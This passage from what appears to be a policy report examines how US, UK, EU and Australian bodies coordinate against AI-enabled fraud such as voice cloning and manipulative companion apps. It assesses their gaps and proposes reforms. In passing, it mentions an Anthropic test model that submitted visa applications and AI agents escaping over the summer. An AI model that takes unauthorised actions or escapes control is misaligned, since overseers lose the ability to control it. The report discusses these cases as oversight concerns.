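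Babwah Brennen and colleagues identify timing as the main weakness of general consumer laws, which don't require companies to test or audit their systems before someone suffers harm. An old law may also fit new conduct badly. For example, price-fixing laws usually require an agreement between competitors, which is hard to prove when landlords use the same software and it raises all their rents.

The argument fits one fraud in Atherton's list fairly well. In March 2026 a caller reportedly used an AI imitation of a Washington man's daughter in a $13,000 extortion scam. The extortion was illegal with or without AI, and the hard part is finding the caller. Some state bills would add a separate charge for using AI in a crime, but none had passed when Babwah Brennen and colleagues wrote. Another charge also wouldn't help identify an anonymous caller.

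Existing law is less certain to cover the firm that supplied the voice, if a firm did, because the case would depend on the unfairness argument made against Speechify. Even if that argument succeeded, the firm would have had no clear duty to check consent before the call. Existing law is therefore enough to punish the caller, but not to make a supplier help prevent the next call. A consent rule would have limited benefit because it wouldn't stop criminals who run free software on their own computers, but that doesn't mean existing law already does the same job.

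The persuasion case, from the same list, is an AI tool reportedly backed by Philip Morris that generated responses opposing stricter EU tobacco rules in May 2026. If an American company backed a similar tool during a public consultation in the United States, there would be a company to pursue, but the tool's users might sincerely agree with what it wrote for them. The officials reading the responses might mistake a corporate campaign for public opinion, but they aren't consumers. The FTC might have a deception case if the tool hid its sponsor from users, though it would have to show that the omission mattered to them as customers.

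The First Amendment also limits what a new US law could do. As Babwah Brennen and colleagues explain, it generally protects even false or misleading speech, with narrow exceptions such as fraud and defamation. States have more room to ban specific falsehoods about voting, and about a dozen prohibit knowingly spreading false information about when, where or how to vote. Those laws would probably apply to a chatbot that a campaign had instructed to give the wrong election date, but they would not apply to one that wrote thousands of persuasive letters for people willing to sign them. Whether existing law is enough for the letters depends on whether one thinks the government should leave them alone.

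## How the bodies coordinate, and where that fails

No single body has all the powers and expertise needed to build a case against the firm that supplied a cloned voice. The FTC can compel records but has little experience of testing models, while the federal testing centre has that experience but cannot compel records. Governments have created joint bodies to combine such powers and expertise, but a joint body usually has only the powers its members already hold. Its value depends on who attends, what information they receive and whether anyone has to act on it.

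The table applies eight of these arrangements to the hypothetical voice-cloning service, which has 500 criminal customers and a tick-box consent form. The last column shows the first of the five questions (subject, severity, reach, evidence and power) on which the case fails.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What comes in | Must anyone act? | Where the case stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Heads of intelligence, the FTC and the federal personnel office, and a Pentagon official | Incident reports from leading AI developers | No | Subject: fraud isn't on its published agenda |
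| TRAINS Taskforce (US) | The testing centre and mainly security agencies | Results of model tests | No | Subject: national security only |
| Threat Disruption Center (US) | Justice and Homeland Security departments | Victims' complaints, cryptocurrency records | No | Evidence: complaints rarely identify the software |
| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (UK) | CMA, Ofcom, FCA, Information Commissioner | Whatever members choose to share | No | Severity: each member has bigger cases |
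| Criminal misuse team (UK) | AI Security Institute and Home Office | Research and tests | No | Power: it only does research |
| AI Board (EU) | One representative per country | National experience of the AI Act | No | Power: it only advises |
| Consumer enforcement network (EU) | National consumer authorities and the Commission | Requests from one authority to another | Yes, within deadlines | Subject: the victims aren't the firm's customers |
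| National Anti-Scam Centre (Australia) | ACCC, other agencies, banks, phone companies, platforms | Complaints and shared intelligence | Firms in three industries, from March 2027 | Evidence: complaints rarely identify the software |

### Joint leadership in Washington

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026). This puts a consumer regulator and the intelligence agencies in one group, which few governments have tried. But the group has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence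 Force*, 2026), so it has to act through agencies that do.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (first reported by Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The period ends on 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Neither fraud nor persuasion is on the list. Voice cloning is dual-use in a loose sense, but defence and intelligence officials are unlikely to read the term that way when it appears beside biosecurity. Fraud is most likely to reach the Force through its promised outreach to consumers, who would probably bring it up.

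The Force's incident reporting is also slanted toward security. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the four leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and that Michael is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A romance scammer who asks a chatbot for an affectionate message has not hacked or jailbroken anything, so the company would have no reason to report the scam. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI already publish examples of fraudsters using their products. Adding a regular count of accounts closed for fraud to the new system would take little work and would give the FTC figures it lacks.

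Ferguson's two jobs could make companies more guarded. On 14 October the FTC demanded records of safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and in the same week the Force told companies to report such incidents without delay. Stanciuc adds that Ferguson has said companies should not release unsafe AI systems. A company that reports candidly to the Force may therefore be giving a lead to an agency that could sue it. Many critics of fragmented oversight want this kind of quick referral, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to keep reports short.

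American aviation deals with this conflict by having NASA, which can't penalise anyone, collect pilots' confidential safety reports. The aviation regulator generally doesn't use them for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The Force has not announced a similar arrangement.

The White House Accord, which AI chief executives signed in September, also relies on companies' goodwill, and small voice-cloning firms are not party to it. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that six of the participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) met the task force's leaders about the deadlines. They are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).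 Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as nonbinding.

In November the Justice Department set up its own AI task force, which coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement and is its main link to the Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Prosecutors handle fraud every day, so this link might eventually bring fraud to the Force's attention.

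### Joint testing

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce is older and more technical. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024, with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, in the chair. The founding members were:

- the National Institutes of Health
- the Department of Homeland Security, with its cybersecurity agency
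- the Department of Energy, with ten laboratories
- the Department of Defense, through its digital and AI office and the National Security Agency

They share experts and equipment, design tests together and jointly assess models for risks to national security and public safety. None of the named members is a consumer agency. In May 2026 NIST updated the announcement to say that participants came from more than ten agencies, but it did not name the additions. There may be few, since the named members already total eight if the Defense and Homeland Security units are counted separately and the institute's own department is included. The FTC could be among the unnamed members, but NIST has not indicated that it is.

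"Public safety" is broad enough to include fraud, although NIST's examples run from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities. If the FTC joined, its staff could ask for one more test during an exercise already planned, such as checking whether a model will pose as a grandson who needs bail money. But some of the work requires security clearances, and developers who share unreleased models might object to an enforcement agency watching the tests. A separate group that tested products already on sale would avoid both problems, because anyone can buy those.

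### Forums of regulators

In Britain the CMA, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the FCA joined the following year. The forum pools research and tries to stop its members from giving firms contradictory instructions. It has no legal powers, and the AI Security Institute is not a member.

The forum is easier for companies to use than for victims. In a one-year pilot that began in April 2024, innovators could send one question that fell under at least two regulators and receive one answer. Nobody offered an equivalent service to people harmed by products that fall under two regulators. Three of the forum's members regulate, or may soon regulate, some part of the companion app that guilt-trips users who try to leave. The forum is the obvious place for them to agree who acts first, but they can all decline the case.

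In 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended putting the forum on a statutory footing, with duties on its members to consult and cooperate. The government didn't take this up.

The law also limits what members can pass on. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 makes it an offence to disclose much of what the CMA learns about a business, except for permitted purposes. The CMA can use information for its own work, so it could probably ask the institute to test a product for a case. It would be harder for the CMA to hand over complaints for the institute's research, because many of the permitted purposes involve another body's legal functions and the institute has no legal functions.

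The EU's AI Board has one representative from each member country and advises on applying the AI Act consistently. The AI Office attends without a vote. Other authorities can attend by invitation, so a consumer authority might be invited only after somebody has noticed a consumer problem.

Authorities in the EU's consumer enforcement network must respond to each other's requests, a duty the other forums lack. When a trader in one country harms consumers in another, the authority in the consumers' country can ask its counterpart in the trader's country for information and normally get it within 30 days. It can also ask for enforcement, which the counterpart should normally complete within six months. The network can act with the Commission against large traders. In November 2024 it told the online marketplace Temu to stop several practices, including fake discounts and false claims that stock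 or time was running out.

That experience would transfer well to a companion app with paying subscribers in ten countries. But the deadlines apply only to a list of mainly consumer laws, and when lawmakers passed the AI Act in 2024, they did not add it to the list. An authority that wanted to use the Act's ban on manipulation would have to work through a separate set of bodies. The network also doesn't help much with the cloned voice, because the consumer laws on its list mostly protect a trader's own customers.

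### Joint teams and shared centres

Some governments have put staff from different organisations on the same cases, which tends to produce more than meetings do.

Fraud is plainly part of the job of the British institute's criminal misuse team, and the team's work with the Home Office gives researchers a route to the department responsible for policing. But neither the institute nor the Home Office regulates companies that sell AI tools. If the team found that a popular cloning service accepted any ticked box as consent, the Home Office could warn the police and the public, but the service could carry on as before.

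Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, which the ACCC has run since July 2023, brings together banks, phone companies, platforms and government agencies. Its temporary "fusion cells" each spend some months on one kind of scam. The ACCC and ASIC jointly led the first, on investment scams, from August 2023 to February 2024. It led to the removal of 220 scam websites and more than 1,000 adverts, fake articles and videos. It also diverted 113 calls meant for known scammers to a recorded warning.

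The 113 calls are the smallest figure but the best evidence, because each one involved somebody trying to ring a fraudster. The websites and adverts are harder to value because a fraudster can replace them quickly. Reported losses in Australia fell while the centre was operating, but the fall had several possible causes, and nobody has compared places with and without the centre's help.

The United States set up something similar on 19 November 2026. The Justice and Homeland Security departments run the Threat Disruption Center, which will sort victims' complaints, map criminal networks and give companies a direct contact, according to *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime* (Greig, 2026). TRM Labs, which supplies the center's technology, says it has identified 101 new fraud networks, sought the removal of over 1,600 scam websites and entered over 6,600 cryptocurrency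 addresses in a screening network. Opening another cryptocurrency address costs a criminal almost nothing, so identifying the 101 networks matters most, if investigators follow up.

Pooling complaints helps most with the severity question, because an analyst who links the invented service's many small frauds can see their total size. It helps less with the evidence question, because the new center's first results are about websites and payments, and a voice on the phone leaves neither. To find out which service produced the voice, staff would have to ask victims about it and then obtain suspects' account records.

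The FTC receives a large share of the country's fraud complaints, but it is not one of the two departments running the center. The value of the center's map will therefore depend partly on how fully the FTC shares those complaints.

### Across borders

The network of AI institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members run joint tests to check whether their results are comparable, and a 2025 exercise on AI agents covered fraud. That exercise was meant to improve testing methods, so it produced no findings against a particular product that a regulator could use. The network has no enforcement role, and neither do most of its members in their own countries.

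Consumer agencies coordinate through the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network (ICPEN). Its members share information and run "sweeps", in which many agencies check websites for the same problem at the same time. In a 2024 sweep, 27 authorities looked at 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions and found that about 76% used at least one possible dark pattern. Sweeps would also work well for checking companion apps for guilt-based farewells or voice-cloning services for proper consent checks, and they need no access to unreleased models. After a sweep, each agency still has to decide whether to bring a case under its own law.

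Agencies working on cross-border cases also need permission to exchange confidential files. The FTC gets much of its authority to share these files, and to gather evidence for foreign agencies, from a 2006 law that Congress extended in 2020 until September 2027.

Police can go further, since fraud is a crime almost everywhere. In September 2026 the US Scam Center Strike Force and the Treasury acted together against Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-run online marketplace that served scammers, and restrained $52 million in laundered cryptocurrency. The Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026) describes this as the result of one day. According to Greig, victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025. That is about $57 million a day, slightly more than the operation restrained.

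Xinbi is also interesting because it is a supplier. The authorities went after a shared service instead of individual callers, in line with the idea of fraud infrastructure. But such services return quickly. Telegram shut down the channels of Xinbi and a rival linked to Huione in May 2025, and within weeks much of the trade had moved elsewhere.

Police cooperation also depends on someone having committed a crime. The marketplace's operators allegedly dealt knowingly with criminals, whereas the hypothetical cloning company only failed to check, which is not a crime in most countries. Police would find the company's records useful but would rarely target the company itself.

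In the United States, the Justice Department (2026) reports action in more than 400 cases against over 800 defendants since Trump signed an order on scams on 6 March, which it notes is a large number by its past standards. At the invented service's rate of 20 victims a week for each criminal, 800 defendants would account for 16,000 victims a week, but the effect on total fraud depends on whether others replace them.

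The newest international agreement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The signatories set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, Google and Meta did not sign. Meta's absence matters most for fraud, because so many investment scams start with its adverts. The signatories would also need to count an accumulation of small incidents as a "serious incident", which the incident rules in force elsewhere mostly do not.

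### Widening the institute's remit

The simplest reform is to tell security institutes to cover fraud and persuasion. Britain's institute already has fraud in its remit and has run some of the best experiments on persuasion, but this hasn't made enforcement against the cloning service or the companion app any more likely. A wider remit changes the answer to the first question and improves the evidence without giving an institute enforcement powers.

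The most detailed US plan for a stronger testing body would still leave a gap between consumer regulators and security institutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre, "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff, a set-up cost of $155–275 million and an annual budget of $67–155 million. The centre would focus on large-scale dangers such as weapons and loss of control, and the partners it names are the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

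The memo nevertheless cites a 442% rise in "AI-enhanced voice phishing" in 2024 as evidence of the threat. That figure appears to come from the security company CrowdStrike, which measured growth in all voice phishing, with or without AI, between the first and second halves of the year. So the memo uses phone fraud to help justify the centre's budget, although the centre does not work on it.

Two other powers discussed in the memo would be more useful. It suggests that the White House study whether the centre needs compulsory incident reporting, backed by subpoenas as in transport-accident investigations, and a legal right of access to models. A body with those powers could demand a cloning firm's customer records. If Congress ever grants them, the definition of an incident will determine whether fraud counts as one.

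Widening the remit may not change what staff work on. Biber's theory of neglect predicts that they will keep favouring work that is easier to measure, such as cyberattack tests, and the escapes of AI agents over the summer have given them good reasons to do so. A separate team with its own budget would help, and a small one might be enough to check products already on sale.

### Technical staff and access for consumer regulators

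The alternative is to bring technical expertise into the bodies that already have powers. The CMA has had a data and technology unit since 2019, and the FTC set up an Office of Technology in 2023. Engineers could help the FTC write orders precise enough to survive the kind of challenge that LabMD won, and could judge whether a company's own experiments show that guilt trips keep users online.

Recruitment is the main difficulty because AI companies pay far more and the few specialists would be scattered across several agencies. Lending institute staff to a regulator for the length of a case would be cheaper than hiring a second team.

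Early access to models is probably of limited use to consumer regulators. An executive order of June 2026 lets national security agencies see the most cyber-capable systems before release, if companies agree, but gives the government no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Security agencies need that time to prepare for new hacking abilities. A consumer regulator mostly deals with products already on sale, which it can test by signing up as a customer. Testing does not give it the company's data on who uses the product and what happens to them, but the FTC and the CMA can already demand those records. Money for early access would therefore be better spent on staff who can interpret them.

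This reform does little for political persuasion. However many engineers the CMA hired, a campaign that sells nothing would still be outside consumer law.

### A duty to refer findings

A third reform would require an institute that finds a serious weakness in a product to report it to a named regulator. The regulator would then have until a set deadline to act or explain why it will not. The EU's consumer network and the AI Office's four-month deadline for replying to national authorities show that such deadlines can work between regulators. No security institute without enforcement powers has an equivalent duty.

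The reply matters most because much of the neglect described earlier happens without any decision, as other cases take priority. A refusal with reasons would give victims, journalists and members of parliament something to question. Regulators could in turn have a duty to send institutes regular summaries of complaints that mention AI, which would help testers choose what to examine.

The strongest objection is that developers may stop voluntarily letting an institute test their unreleased models if the results go straight to an agency that can fine them. The confidentiality clause in the American bill H.R. 9363 would protect developers against that disclosure. But the duty could be limited to products already on the market, tested without the developer's confidential help. It would still cover the cloning service, and sharing unreleased models would carry no new risk for developers.

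A duty to refer findings also requires a body that can receive them. In Britain, the institute could refer the cloning service to the Information Commissioner and the companion app to the CMA, but it would have no body to notify if it found that a model was unusually good at winning votes with accurate arguments.

This reform works better when combined with others. Suppose, for illustration, that the cloning case has an 80% chance of passing the subject question, 30% for severity, 60% for reach, 20% for evidence and 50% for power. Its chance of passing all five is about 1.4%. If referral raises the evidence figure to 80%, the overall chance becomes 5.8%. If pooled complaints instead raise severity to 80%, it becomes 3.8%. Doing both brings it to 15.4%, about twice the gain of the two separate changes added together. Whatever the exact figures, the chances multiply, so a government that fixes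 one question and sees little improvement may wrongly conclude that the reform failed.

### One lead body

Buzbee's theory suggests that shared problems suffer because nobody takes the blame for them, and that a named leader would take it. The United States has several candidates to lead on scams. A House bill, the Strategic Task Force on Scam Prevention Act, would create a joint task force with the FTC at its centre (Bracken, 2026, *House advances bill putting ‘undermined’ FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts*). The GAO found 13 federal agencies working on scams without a common strategy, and in 2025 it recommended that the FBI lead the work on one. The administration's effort runs through the Justice and Homeland Security departments. If all three went ahead, responsibility for scams would still be divided.

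Bracken reports that a senior Democrat doubts a weakened FTC could manage the job. The FTC also has no legal authority over banks, or over phone companies when they carry calls, so it could chair meetings with their regulators but couldn't overrule them. Australia's scams framework avoids this problem by leaving banks and phone companies with their own regulators while the ACCC leads, so it depends less on goodwill.

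The case for a single lead is much weaker for persuasion. A body responsible for "AI manipulation" in general would cover companion apps, hidden adverts and election campaigns, and its election work would draw it into political disputes. Whichever government was in power could also appoint its head. Separating these subjects is somewhat less efficient, but it lets a consumer regulator deal with companion apps without taking a position on how people vote.
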